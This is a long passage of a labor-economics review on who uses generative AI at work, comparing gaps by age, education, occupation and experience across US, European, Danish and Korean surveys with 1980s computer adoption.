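The pencil test is strong evidence against Krueger's method, but it doesn't show that computers had no effect. *Returns to pencil use revisited* found that the wage premium for using pencils had vanished in Germany by 1998/99, while the premium for using computers remained. It also found that the spread of computers, unlike that of pencils, had moved occupations away from routine work and toward analysis and dealing with people.

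David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had described that shift in the United States in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and make people more productive at solving problems and communicating. Graduates benefit because their jobs involve more problem-solving and communication, even if they are no better than anyone else at using a computer. Sorting can therefore produce skill bias in the wage researchers' sense. The size of the effect is uncertain. Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger estimated, in a study summarized in NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, that computers might explain 30 to 50% of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970.

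Generative AI is hard to fit into this account because it can draft a legal memo or write code, tasks for which nobody could have given an earlier computer a complete set of rules. AI may help graduates do more of this work, or it may let employers get the same work done with fewer graduates. Graduates would use it heavily in either case, but *D* would tend to rise in the first case and fall in the second.

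Timing was another problem for the computer explanation. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that wage inequality in the United States had leveled off in the 1990s, even though computers kept improving. Handel found that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 had come in the early 1980s, when personal computers had barely begun to spread. Krueger reports that fewer than 10% of American workplaces had one in 1984.

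Changes in supply can explain some of this pattern. The relative number of college workers grew quickly in the 1970s and more slowly in the 1980s, so the college premium could fall and then rise even if demand grew steadily throughout. Katz and Murphy's estimates, which assume steady growth in demand, follow the premium fairly well for most of the period. But they fit worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, which includes the years when Handel found that inequality grew most, so changes in supply only partly resolve the objection about timing.

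Researchers could run a version of the pencil test for AI by asking the same workers about their use of chatbots, spreadsheets and video calls. If graduates were ahead by about as much in all three, most of the education gap in AI use would probably come from office work in general rather than from anything specific to AI.

### Comparative advantage

Whether AI is worth using for a task depends on more than how well it does the task. It also depends on how well the worker does it and what the worker's time costs. This is the idea behind the index that Lindenlaub and colleagues built from the German survey. A simple way to write the comparison is that AI is worth using when

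a/c > y/w

where *a* is what AI produces in an hour of use, *c* is the cost of that hour, *y* is what the worker produces in an hour without it, and *w* is the hourly wage. Each side is output per euro. AI has a comparative advantage in the task if its output per euro is higher than the worker's. An exposure score contains information only about *a*.

Graduates might adopt AI first for the parts of their jobs that have least to do with their training. Suppose an engineer earns €60 an hour and writes three pages of a report in that time, so each page costs €20. A clerk who earns €24 an hour and writes two pages in that time produces them for €12 each. If a page written with AI costs €15, using AI saves money on the engineer's pages but not on the clerk's, even though the engineer writes faster. The engineer's wage reflects her skill at engineering, so it is expensive to have her write reports.

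The example exaggerates the effect of wages. Much of the cost of using AI is the time people spend writing requests and checking answers, and that time also costs more for an engineer. If the user's time were the only cost, the wage would cancel out and only the time saved would matter. Employers also have more reason than employees to compare the cost of using AI with the value of the time it saves. Someone on a fixed salary who chooses to use a chatbot probably wants to finish sooner or do better work, and has no reason to think about their hourly cost.

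Lindenlaub and colleagues report that their index and exposure scores give substantially different results for about 30% of workers. But exposure may predict adoption better in some countries or surveys than in others. In the German data, it explained 14% of the differences in adoption between occupations, while Bick and colleagues found that some exposure scores explained about half in the United States. If exposure explains more of adoption, more of the education gap could come from graduates working in exposed occupations.

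### Predictions for use, gains and pay

The explanations imply different things about people who do the same job. The table shows what we should see if each explanation were the only true one.

| Explanation | Education gap within an occupation | Gains among users | Graduates' relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates gain more from AI | Remains, even after everyone has learned to use it | Usually larger for graduates | Rises if *σ* is above 1 |
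| Graduates learn new tools more easily | Remains at first, then narrows as the tool becomes familiar | Equal, or smaller for graduates | Rises for as long as graduates stay ahead with new tools |
| Graduates hold different jobs | Little or none, if people in the occupation do the same tasks | Equal for the same task | Rises or falls, depending on whether AI helps with graduates' work or replaces it |

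If graduates adopt AI first because they find it easier to learn, those who adopt could gain less from it than less educated adopters, who would mostly be the workers with the most to gain. But if graduates are also better at judging when to use AI, this difference could be hidden, because they should gain more from each use. Experiments that give everyone the tool and the same training are a better test of whether graduates gain more, because the results don't depend on who chooses to adopt.

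Pay is harder to interpret. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official labor market records. Such records can show whether users already earned more before chatbots existed, which Krueger's single-year comparison of users and non-users could not. But even a reliable estimate of how AI affects its users' pay would not measure *D*. If AI lets accountants do the same work in half the time, the price of accounting may fall, and accountants who never use AI will earn less too. Users would then do better than non-users in the same occupation even as demand for accountants as a whole fell.

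## What population surveys found and how they measured it

Simple rates of use are enough to test some of these predictions, especially the ones about age. The most detailed American rates come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that economists have run since 2020. Each round reaches about 5,000 people, and the survey has included questions about generative AI since 2024. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) used the August and November 2024 rounds to compare the first workers to use AI with the first to use personal computers.

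### How the US survey works

Bick and colleagues based their main question on one from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly employment survey, which in October 1984 asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Their survey defines generative AI, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asks workers whether they use it for their job. It leaves out "directly", as the government survey did from 2001. A manager whose assistant drafts letters with ChatGPT might therefore say yes, even though the 1984 wording excluded managers whose secretaries used a word processor.

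The respondents belong to a panel of about 15 million people who signed up with the survey company Qualtrics and are paid a small amount for each survey. Because people choose to join, the panel isn't a random sample. Bick and colleagues set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the government survey. For example, people aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7% of respondents in 2024 but 15% of the population, so each of their answers counted for more. People with no education beyond high school were also underrepresented, and their answers were weighted in the same way. The weights also make the mix of occupations similar to that in the government survey.

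### AI users in 2024 and computer users in 1984

In the two 2024 rounds, 26.5% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. In 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, 25% used a computer.

| Workers | Used generative AI for work, 2024 | Used a computer for work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Postgraduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |
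| Aged 18–29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Aged 30–39 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| Aged 40–49 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Aged 50–64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |

The AI rates come from the paper's February 2025 revision and cover 6,951 workers.

Workers with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use computers in 1984 and generative AI in 2024. Computers were expensive in 1984, and only about 5% of adults used one at home. Anyone can try ChatGPT for free, and 34% of adults used generative AI outside work in 2024. If the price of computers had been the main cause of the education gap in 1984, the gap for AI should be much smaller. A cause present in both periods, such as graduates doing more office work, fits the data better.

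Office work is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. In 1984, computer use ranged from over 90% in computer and mathematical occupations to under 10% in most manual and personal service jobs. In August 2024, AI use ranged only from about 50% in computer and mathematical occupations to 12.5% in personal services. AI use differed less between kinds of job, but the education gap was nearly as large as it had been for computers. This suggests that more of the gap now comes from differences between people in the same kind of job, although the jobs graduates hold have also changed since 1984.

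The figures for men and women show that jobs can strongly affect such gaps. In 1984, 29.6% of women and 21.6% of men used a computer at work, largely because so many women were secretaries. More men than women use generative AI, at 29.1% compared with 23.5%.

### A drop after 50

AI use was almost the same in the three younger age groups and 13 points lower among workers aged 50 to 64. Each younger group had roughly 1,600 respondents, so differences of up to about three points between them could easily be due to chance, but the 13-point drop is much too large for that.

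This pattern fits poorly with a generational break around the 1980 birth year, since people born then were 44 in 2024. About half of the workers in their 40s were digital immigrants, in Prensky's terms. If those workers had used AI at the same rate as people over 50, and the rest at the same rate as people in their 30s, about 24% of the group would have used it, but 30.5% did. A break among people born in the mid-1970s would fit, but those people left high school before most homes had the internet.

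The looser version of the digital-native account, which doesn't assume a sharp break between generations, predicts that use declines steadily with age. The American rates show no such decline before 50, whereas use in the Korean survey fell from the 40s onward. Americans aged 58 to 64, the oldest in the 2024 survey, also fit this account poorly. They belong to the age group that uses AI least, but they were 18 to 24 in 1984, when people under 30 used computers at work more than people over 50 did.

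If people near retirement had too little time to benefit from learning, we would expect use to drop late in working life. But the oldest group covers 15 years, so its average of 17.5% can't show where the drop occurs. The rate could be 25% among workers in their early 50s and 10% among those in their early 60s, which would fit this explanation. It could also be 17.5% throughout, which would not fit, because a 50-year-old has more than enough time to make up for a few hours spent learning.

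Workers under 30 used AI no more than workers in their 40s did, so these rates provide no evidence that beginners adopt first. But many workers under 30 have not yet finished their education or reached an office job, so beginners could still tend to adopt first without it appearing in these averages.

The first version of the paper, from September 2024, reported a steeper decline with age. It used only the August round, with 3,216 workers, and the rates from the youngest age group to the oldest were 34.5%, 34.6%, 29.5% and 16.7%. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) summarizes them as a fall from about 34% under the age of 40 to 17% at 50 and over, so readers may still see this summary.

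The two versions differ most for the youngest workers. If the revision left the August answers unchanged, only about 23 or 24% of workers under 30 used AI in November, about ten points fewer than in August. A fall that large is more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey than a change in what young workers did. The August round included only about 320 workers aged 18 to 24, before weighting. The pattern among workers under 50 is therefore less certain than the drop in use after 50, which appears in both versions. Even the August rates fit a break at 1980 only loosely, because workers in their 40s used AI at a rate closer to that of people in their 30s than of people over 50.

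### Smaller gaps in another American survey

Pew Research Center's *Workers' exposure to AI*, based on an October 2024 survey of American workers, found much smaller gaps by age and education. In that survey, 17% of workers under 50 did at least some of their work with AI, compared with 13% of those aged 50 and over, a gap of 4 points. The shares were 20% for workers with a bachelor's degree and 13% for those without one, a gap of 7 points. The same splits in the Real-Time Population Survey give gaps of about 13 points by age and 20 by education.

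Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. A worker who asks a chatbot to check an email once a week uses generative AI for their job, but might not say that AI does some of their work. A stricter threshold would shrink the gaps in percentage points, but the relative gaps were smaller too. Workers under 50 were 1.3 times as likely as older workers to meet Pew's threshold, and 1.7 times as likely to meet the Real-Time Population Survey's. Pew asked about AI in general, not just generative AI, which may explain some of this. Older workers and workers without degrees may be just as likely as others to use AI that plans delivery routes or detects faults on a production line.

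Pew Research Center also asked people who didn't use AI at work whether it could do some of their work. Among those with a degree, 44% thought it could do at least some, compared with 22% of those without one. The age gap was smaller, with 34% of people under 50 and 25% of older people thinking so. This fits the idea that graduates have more tasks for which AI is useful, but it only shows what people believed, and those who know little about AI may underestimate what it could do for them. Pew asked only non-users, so the results also leave out graduates who had already started using AI because they held this belief.

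In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations about ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found similar rates of use by age and education in their American data, although occupations in the two countries don't match exactly. The American gaps therefore probably don't result only from using one online panel.

### Three European rates

Europe has no single figure for AI use at work. Henseke compares three, which range from 12% to 30%.

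| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | About 36,600 workers in 35 countries, face to face | AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", such as ChatGPT | 12% |
| Eurostat household survey, 2025 | People aged 16 to 74, whether or not they worked | Generative AI in the previous three months, including for work | About 15% |
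| Telephone survey, 2024–25 | Workers in the European Union | "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in the previous 12 months | 30% |

Question wording explains part of the range in results. A question about AI-powered tools also covers translation programs, and a 12-month period includes people who tried something once and gave up. The face-to-face survey's question was narrower because it covered only complex mental tasks, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to tidy up emails may not think of that as one.

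The three surveys also differ in date and coverage, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. Most of the face-to-face interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and AI use was growing quickly. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The middle figure is also a share of everyone aged 16 to 74 rather than of workers alone. Eurostat found that 32.7% of people in that age group had used generative AI and that 46.1% of those users had used it for work, which gives 15%. If two-thirds of the age group had jobs and only they used AI for work, the rate among workers would be about 23%.

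The choice of population affects the age gap even more than the overall rate. Eurostat's 57-point gap includes students and pensioners and counts use for any purpose. The gap in use for work was 11 points between the youngest and oldest workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, although the two figures also come from different places and years.

Henseke checked the 12% figure against employer data. Among employees of comparable organizations in the European Union, 13.8% used AI, close to the 13.5% of firms that did. This match offers only limited support, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses AI. A comparison across countries and industries is more convincing, because more workers used AI where more firms did, with a correlation of 0.86.

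### People who say they have never heard of it

The Real-Time Population Survey asked people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In 2024, the 25.5% who said no skipped the remaining questions about AI and counted as non-users.

Some people who told surveys they had never heard of generative AI were probably users. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. They asked one group the older question first, whether they had heard of generative AI, and 79.6% said yes. They first asked the other group whether they used it, and non-users could then say that they didn't because they had never heard of it. In that group, 88.4% had heard of it. Among people who had heard of it, the share using it was similar in both groups, so the older order had missed users as well as non-users who knew of it. Bick and colleagues suggest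 that some people said no because they guessed it would mean fewer questions.

If a survey's screening question misses some AI users, the effect on the measured gap between groups depends on which users it misses. Suppose 40% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI. If the question misses one in ten users in each group, the measured rates are 36% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. If it misses no graduate users but one in five of the others, the measured rates are 40% and 16%, and the gap grows to 24 points.

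The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* corrects for the problem by giving more weight to users in the 2024 rounds, separately by age, education and other characteristics. This raises reported use by about five or six points. The share of adults who used generative AI in late 2024, for example, rises from 39.6% to 45%. Bick and colleagues report that the correction didn't alter the general patterns. The AI rates in the table of 2024 and 1984 users predate the correction, so they are probably several points too low, but the pattern across groups should be about right.

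### Online panels and face-to-face interviews

People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, name this selection as the main potential concern about their survey. Weighting can't remove it, because if the survey reaches too few people over 50, the weights only give more influence to those who did answer, who are still the kind of people who answer surveys online.

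This matters especially for the digital-native account, because an online panel could hide the differences in ease with technology that the account says cause the age gap. Suppose that 30% of people who are comfortable with technology use AI, whatever their age, and 10% of other people do. If 80% of younger workers and 50% of older workers are comfortable with technology, the true rates of AI use are 26% and 20%. But if 95% of panel members in both age groups are comfortable with technology, the survey would find a rate of 29% in each group and no gap.

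Comparisons with other surveys suggest that the Real-Time Population Survey's estimates of overall use are roughly right. Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a different online panel in December 2024 and found that 27.1% of workers used AI for their job, compared with 26.5% in their own survey. But two online panels could share the same bias. A better comparison is a Pew survey from February 2024 that selected people by postal address and included people without internet access. It found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. Later that year, 29% of respondents in the Real-Time Population Survey used it.

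Surveys can find the same overall rate but different gaps between groups, because errors in different age groups can cancel out. The European Working Conditions Survey is less prone to such errors because interviewers visited a random sample of people. But its lower rate can't be used to measure the American panel's bias, because the two surveys covered different countries and used different questions.

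### Occasional and daily use

The age gap also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. The first version of the paper reports how often people used AI at work in August 2024.

| Workers | Use it for their job | Used it in the last week | Used it every workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 34.5% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Aged 30–39 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| Aged 40–49 | 29.5% | 27.0% | 12.1% |
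| Aged 50–64 | 16.7% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| No bachelor's degree | 19.6% | 16.2% | 6.8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 39.4% | 34.5% | 14.5% |
| Postgraduate degree | 40.9% | 37.1% | 18.7% |

By the loosest measure of use, workers under 30 were five percentage points ahead of workers in their 40s. The two groups were almost equally likely to have used AI in the last week, and workers in their 40s were slightly more likely to use it every day. The youngest group had more occasional users. This does not fit well with the idea that the youngest workers find AI easiest to use, although the figures are from August and come from the same small sample of young people.

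The oldest workers were about half as likely as the youngest to use AI by all three measures. However, the gap fell from 18 percentage points for any use to 6 for daily use, because few people of any age used AI daily. By contrast, workers with a postgraduate degree were 2.1 times as likely as workers without a degree to use AI at all, and 2.8 times as likely to use it every workday. Surveys that count only daily users will therefore make education look more important relative to age.

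In 2025 data from the same survey, the share of workers using AI ranged from 19% in personal services to 63% in computer and mathematical occupations. Among users, the share of working hours spent with AI varied much less, from about 9% to 18%. Users in office and administrative jobs spent the largest share of their hours with it, although only 27% of workers in those jobs used it. Perhaps getting started is the main difficulty, and most people find plenty of uses once they do. Or, in jobs where few people use AI, the users may be those with the most suitable work.

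### Use outside work

People can use a chatbot at home whatever their job. If jobs were the only reason for the age and education gaps at work, those gaps should disappear at home. If upbringing were the main reason for the age gap, that gap should be about as large at home as at work.

The August 2024 results fall between the two. Bick and colleagues found that demographic groups differed in similar ways outside work and at work, but the differences outside work were smaller. The gaps between occupations were also smaller outside work. At work, 49% of managers and 12.5% of personal service workers used generative AI, a gap of about 37 points. Outside work, the shares were 47% and 27%, a gap of 20 points.

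Jobs therefore seem to cause a good part of the difference, but some of it seems to come from the people themselves. Work may explain some of this too, because a person who learns to use a chatbot in the office can go on using it at home. In their 2026 paper on tasks, Bick and colleagues report evidence that adoption at work leads to adoption outside it. Home use is therefore an imperfect measure of what people would do if they all had the same job.

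### Chat and browsing records

Records of actual use don't depend on people's memory or on what they think counts as AI. For their paper on tasks, Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published studies of chats on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Writing was the most common use of generative AI in both the 2025 study of ChatGPT and earlier rounds of the survey. Results for detailed work tasks were much less similar across the four sources, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two.

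Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because chat records rarely include the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into a category for editing written materials or documents, but the US government's occupation database lists that task for jobs held by only 2.4% of workers. If a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording, the chat looks like editing, although the lawyer is drafting a contract. Without knowing users' occupations, researchers can't tell whether graduates use AI more than other people in the same job.

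Chat records also lack people who don't use the product, which makes it hard to measure adoption gaps. In the Pew survey, 73% of workers who used AI were under 50, but so were 65% of those who didn't, because most workers are under 50. A chat company could at best see the first number, which on its own would exaggerate younger workers' lead. If it counted messages instead of people, a student who sent 50 a day would count 50 times as much as an accountant who sent one a day.

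Website traffic data cover more products but contain even less information about individuals. Henseke describes a study by Liu and Wang that compared countries using traffic data and Google searches. It found that use of generative AI was related to the share of young people in the population, as well as to education, digital infrastructure and fluency in English. This doesn't show that young people made the visits, because countries with more young people may differ in other ways.

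Browsing records from a panel of individuals or households are better suited to measuring gaps between groups, because they include people who never visit an AI website. If researchers also know the panelists' age and education, they can calculate each group's adoption rate without asking anyone what they use. The records can still miss chatbot use on phones, activity on an employer's computer, and generative AI built into other software, which 14% of American adults used according to the 2024 survey.

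## Comparisons of workers in the same occupation

Graduates can be much more likely than other workers to use AI even if education makes no difference within any occupation. Suppose that 50% of office workers and 10% of manual workers use AI, regardless of education, and that 70% of graduates but only 25% of other workers have office jobs. The share of graduates who use AI is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. For other workers it is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%, so the whole 18-point gap comes from the difference in the jobs the two groups hold.

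Gaps can be much larger when the figures are not adjusted for occupation. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that in the German survey by Arntz and colleagues, almost 80% of employees with a degree or an advanced vocational qualification used AI, compared with just under a third of those with no formal qualifications. Part of this gap comes from the two groups doing very different work.

Sorting among broad groups of occupations probably explains only part of the American education gap, though. If education made no difference within occupations, the gap couldn't be wider than the difference in AI use between the occupations that use it most and least. In the United States in August 2024, that difference was about 37 percentage points, and workers with a bachelor's degree were 20 points ahead of those without one. For sorting to produce all 20 points, graduates would have to be over 50 points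 more likely to hold the jobs with the highest use instead of those with the lowest, and many jobs lie between the two extremes.

### How the Danish survey worked

The most detailed comparison within occupations comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT appeared (*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, 2025). In each occupation, ChatGPT could halve the time needed for at least one task. The 11 were teachers, journalists, software developers, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, legal professionals, and people working in marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support. Together they make up 21% of Danish employment, according to an earlier version of the paper (*The Adoption of ChatGPT*, 2024).

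Statistics Denmark invited 100,000 workers to take the survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 18,000 completed it, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked nearly all of these respondents to government records of their age, earnings and years in the occupation. The records are from 2022, so ChatGPT, which was released that November, could have had little effect on them.

People who like technology may be more willing to answer a survey about it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a test for this, in which the survey invitations offered prizes of randomly chosen sizes. The response rate was 16% for a prize of 1,000 kroner and about 20% for one of 10,000, but the share of respondents who had used ChatGPT for work was 40% in both groups. This suggests that the people persuaded by a bigger prize were about as likely to have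 used ChatGPT for work as the other respondents, but the test doesn't show whether the same is true of the large majority who didn't complete the survey with either prize.

In the 11 occupations, 41% of workers had used ChatGPT for work, and the share ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. The table shows percentage-point differences in that share between workers in the same occupation.

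| Difference between two workers | Same occupation | Other characteristics also equal | Same workplace and similar tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −7.0 | −6.8 | −4.8 |
| Ten more years in the occupation | −13.6 | −6.3 | −2.9 |
| One log point more earnings (about 2.7 times as much) | +2.2 | +8.2 | +4.7 |
| Woman instead of man | −15.9 | −13.8 | −11.8 |

The other characteristics are those in the table and the worker's wealth, which made almost no difference once the rest were equal.

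### Age and experience in Denmark

Older workers used ChatGPT less than younger workers in the same occupation, so differences in occupation can't be the only reason for the age gap. Differences in experience can't be the only reason either, because the estimated age gap hardly changes when experience is held constant. The estimated gap by experience halves when age is held constant, because experienced workers also tend to be older.

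The Danish estimates put a 50-year-old who has just become an accountant 17 percentage points behind a 25-year-old beginner in ChatGPT use. Both are new to the occupation, so experience can't be the only reason for the gap. Something that comes with age or birth year, such as upbringing, habit or the time left until retirement, must account for much of the difference.

Among workers of the same age, ten more years of experience in the occupation is associated with 6.3 points lower use. This fits both explanations based on experience: that skilled workers lose more by switching methods, and that beginners gain more from help. Workers leaned toward the second explanation. On average, they thought that in 38% of their tasks ChatGPT saved less time for people with more expertise, and that in 20% it saved them more.

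The last column of the table compares people in the same workplace who also gave similar ratings to the importance of six typical tasks. The age estimate falls by about 30% and the experience estimate by more than half, so some of the original difference came from older and more experienced people working for different employers or doing different parts of the job. The remaining experience estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.6 points, while the age estimate is more precise, at 3.6 to 6.0 points. Employers can affect the age gap, which was about 40% smaller where they encouraged chatbot use in a second Danish survey in late 2024.

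Controlling for workers' tasks may also remove part of the difference in use, because ChatGPT may already have changed which tasks mattered to the people who used it.

Separating the effects of age and experience also depends on how well the records measure experience. The average respondent was 45 but had only about seven recorded years in the occupation. The monthly job records that Humlum and Vestergaard describe in their later paper begin in 2008. If the experience figures come from those records, an accountant who started in 1990 counts as having no more experience than one who started in 2008. Some of the apparent effect of age would then come from very long experience.

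The age difference doesn't depend much on the definition of use. The July 2024 version of *The Adoption of ChatGPT* also estimates differences as percentages of the average rate. Relative to that average, workers ten years older were 17% less likely to have ever used ChatGPT, 17% less likely to have used it for work, and 20% less likely to have used it in the past two weeks for an important part of their job. Having ever used ChatGPT includes use at home, which employers don't control. A cause that operated only at work would produce a smaller relative gap on that measure.

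### An age gap among digital natives

The same version of the paper reports separate estimates for 3,078 workers aged about 22 to 38 whose high school grades were on record. All were born after 1980, making them digital natives in Prensky's sense, and were decades from retirement. Use of ChatGPT for work was still about 6 percentage points lower for each additional ten years of age, nearly the same as in the full sample. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 10 points.

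The looser version of the digital-native account can explain an age gap within this group if someone born in 1999 had an easier time with new tools than someone born in 1987. A sharp divide between digital natives and digital immigrants can't explain the gap, and neither can a short time to retirement. Experience can't explain it either, because it made no clear difference among these workers.

The youngest workers may also have been more likely to use ChatGPT because they had only just left university. A 24-year-old who graduated in the summer of 2023 could have spent several months using it for coursework, while a 36-year-old had to discover it on the job. Borghans and ter Weel gave a similar explanation for the computer skills of British workers in their 20s. This explanation implies that the advantage goes to people who were students when the technology arrived, rather than to everyone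 who grew up with computers. If so, a 36-year-old who went back to university in 2022 should be as likely to use ChatGPT as the 24-year-old.

### Earnings, schooling and grades in Denmark

Workers who had earned more before ChatGPT appeared were more likely to use it. The raw relationship is weak because older workers earn more but use ChatGPT less. Among workers of the same age, experience and sex, those who had earned twice as much were 5.7 percentage points more likely to use it, or 3.3 points if they also shared a workplace and had similar tasks. The paper reports that a 122% increase in earnings would raise use by ten points, but the 1.22 is a difference in logarithms, so earnings would have to be about 3.4 times as high.

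Humlum and Vestergaard think higher earners adopted more because more able workers are more likely to adopt. That would support the skill-bias explanation, but higher earnings can also reflect a more senior role or a better-paying employer. The estimated link between earnings and adoption shrinks by more than 40% when workplace and tasks are held constant. Comparative advantage would also produce this link, since an hour saved is worth more when the worker is highly paid. Ability is a less convincing reason because, among workers aged 22 to 38, higher earners were no more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

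Two more direct measures of education, years of schooling and high school grades, were uncorrelated with using ChatGPT for work, according to a footnote in Humlum and Vestergaard's paper. In the July 2024 version, workers whose grades were one standard deviation higher were 0.3 percentage points more likely to use it for work, with a standard error of 1 point. They were 1.9 points more likely to have used it for any purpose, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. Henseke cites the Danish survey as showing that college-educated workers were substantially more likely to adopt ChatGPT, but the footnote contradicts this for people in the same occupation.

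The schooling estimate may be less precise than it looks. The July version reports 0.1 points for each extra year, with a standard error of about 0.1 points, which is a tenth of the standard error for grades. In a regression like this, a standard error that small would normally require schooling to vary by something like ten years among workers, which can't be right for people who all finished high school. The numbers would make sense if the records counted schooling in months. Each extra year would then be associated with roughly one point more use, and the five years between high school and a master's degree with roughly six. Rounding makes these figures very approximate, but they would suggest a small, uncertain difference by schooling rather than clearly no difference.

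### The Korean regression

Suh and Oh sampled workers from across the Korean economy, dividing them into 53 occupational groups so that small occupations would be well represented. Their regression includes 4,943 workers and controls for factors including occupation, industry, firm size, income, weekly hours and motivation at work.

| Compared with | Group | Difference in adoption (points) | Margin of error |
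|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 50–59 | Ages 20–29 | +31.6 | 25.5 to 37.7 |
| | Ages 30–39 | +22.6 | 17.9 to 27.3 |
| | Ages 40–49 | +13.8 | 10.1 to 17.5 |
| | Ages 60–64 | −2.1 | −7.0 to 2.8 |
| High school | Elementary school or less | +16.9 | −2.7 to 36.5 |
| | Middle school | +27.2 | −4.2 to 58.6 |
| | Two- or three-year college | +2.5 | −2.2 to 7.2 |
| | Four-year college | +12.8 | 8.7 to 16.9 |
| | Master's degree | +17.8 | 11.1 to 24.5 |
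| | Doctorate | +33.3 | 22.1 to 44.5 |
| Ten fewer years of experience | Ten more years | +1.3 | −0.9 to 3.5 |

The age gap is large even among people with similar jobs. Workers aged 60 to 64 used AI about as much as those in their 50s, which is some evidence against the idea that older workers adopted less because they were close to retirement. If that were the reason, use should drop most at the end of working life. However, people who dislike new technology may retire early, which would raise the rate among those still working in their 60s.

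The digital-native account fits the data better, though imperfectly. About half of the workers in their 40s were digital natives, and the group's rate of AI use was roughly midway between the rates for workers in their 30s and 50s. But if there were a sharp break between natives and non-natives, workers in their 20s and 30s would use AI at the same rate, and the rate was 9 points higher for those in their 20s. That difference is consistent with the looser version of the account and with the idea that recent students had a head start.

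Experience made no clear difference to adoption in Korea. The margin of error rules out a decline as large as the Danish 6.3 points per decade, or even the 2.9 points that remained after the workplace and task controls. This counts against the idea that experienced workers hold back because they are good at older methods. It also counts against the idea that beginners adopt first because they gain more, even though less experienced users in the same survey reported saving more time.

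The two countries look much more alike if we consider age and experience together. Suppose one worker is 30 years older than another and has 15 more years of experience. In Denmark, the older worker would be about 20 points behind because of age and 9 because of experience, or roughly 30 points in all. In Korea, the older worker would be about 32 points behind because of age and 2 points ahead because of experience, which also makes roughly 30. The surveys cover different jobs and kinds of AI, so the close match is partly luck. But the totals are much more similar than the split between age and experience, which is sensitive to how each survey measures experience. If the Korean figure covers a person's whole working life instead of their time in one occupation, it nearly duplicates age, and the regression has little information to separate the two effects.

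Workers with at least a four-year degree were more likely to use generative AI than those who stopped at high school, but workers with two or three years of college were not clearly more likely to. This does not fit well with the view that each additional year of schooling makes new tools easier to learn. The estimated lead for workers with doctorates is so large that it may partly reflect differences in the work they do. Within the same occupational group and industry, a worker with a doctorate might design experiments while one with a high school diploma maintains the equipment.

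The estimates for the least educated workers are high, but too imprecise to be a serious problem for either the skill-bias or the learning account. Each margin of error includes zero as well as values above the estimate for graduates. The survey was also online, and the few people with so little schooling who join an online panel are probably more comfortable with computers than others with similar schooling.

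The Korean results show that sorting between these occupational groups isn't the only reason for the education gap. They don't show whether graduates find generative AI easier to adopt or gain more from using it.

### Exposure and degrees in Europe

Henseke measured how much workers' use of generative AI depends on their jobs, then examined which workers in suitable jobs used it most. The data came from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which covered 35 countries.

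To measure exposure, Henseke and colleagues had language models rate tasks from an OECD survey of adult skills, following the method of *GPTs are GPTs*. They combined the ratings with how often people did each task and flagged the most exposed fifth of jobs. An occupation's score is the share of its workers in flagged jobs. Information technology professionals score highest, and refuse workers and kitchen assistants score among the lowest.

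Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers of the same age, sex and country, use was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference falls to 6.6 points with controls for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points with further controls for industry, workplace size and employment status. These differences are large, given that 12% of all workers used AI.

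This is good evidence for sorting. If graduates' occupations are on average one standard deviation more exposed, exposure alone would put graduates about 5 to 10 points ahead. But the relationship varied by country. One standard deviation more exposure went with about 2 points more use in Romania and Portugal and 16 in Norway. The relationship was strongest in countries where many people work at computers. Once computer use was taken into account, the share of graduates in the workforce made no clear difference to its strength.

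Henseke then compared employees within the same occupational group. Everyone in a group has the same exposure score, so this comparison can't measure the effect of exposure itself, but it showed a wider gap between graduates and others in more exposed groups. For each standard deviation of exposure, the gap widened by 3.8 points when Henseke considered degrees alone, and by 2.7 points when he also allowed for sex, training, the kind of tasks people did and their influence at work.

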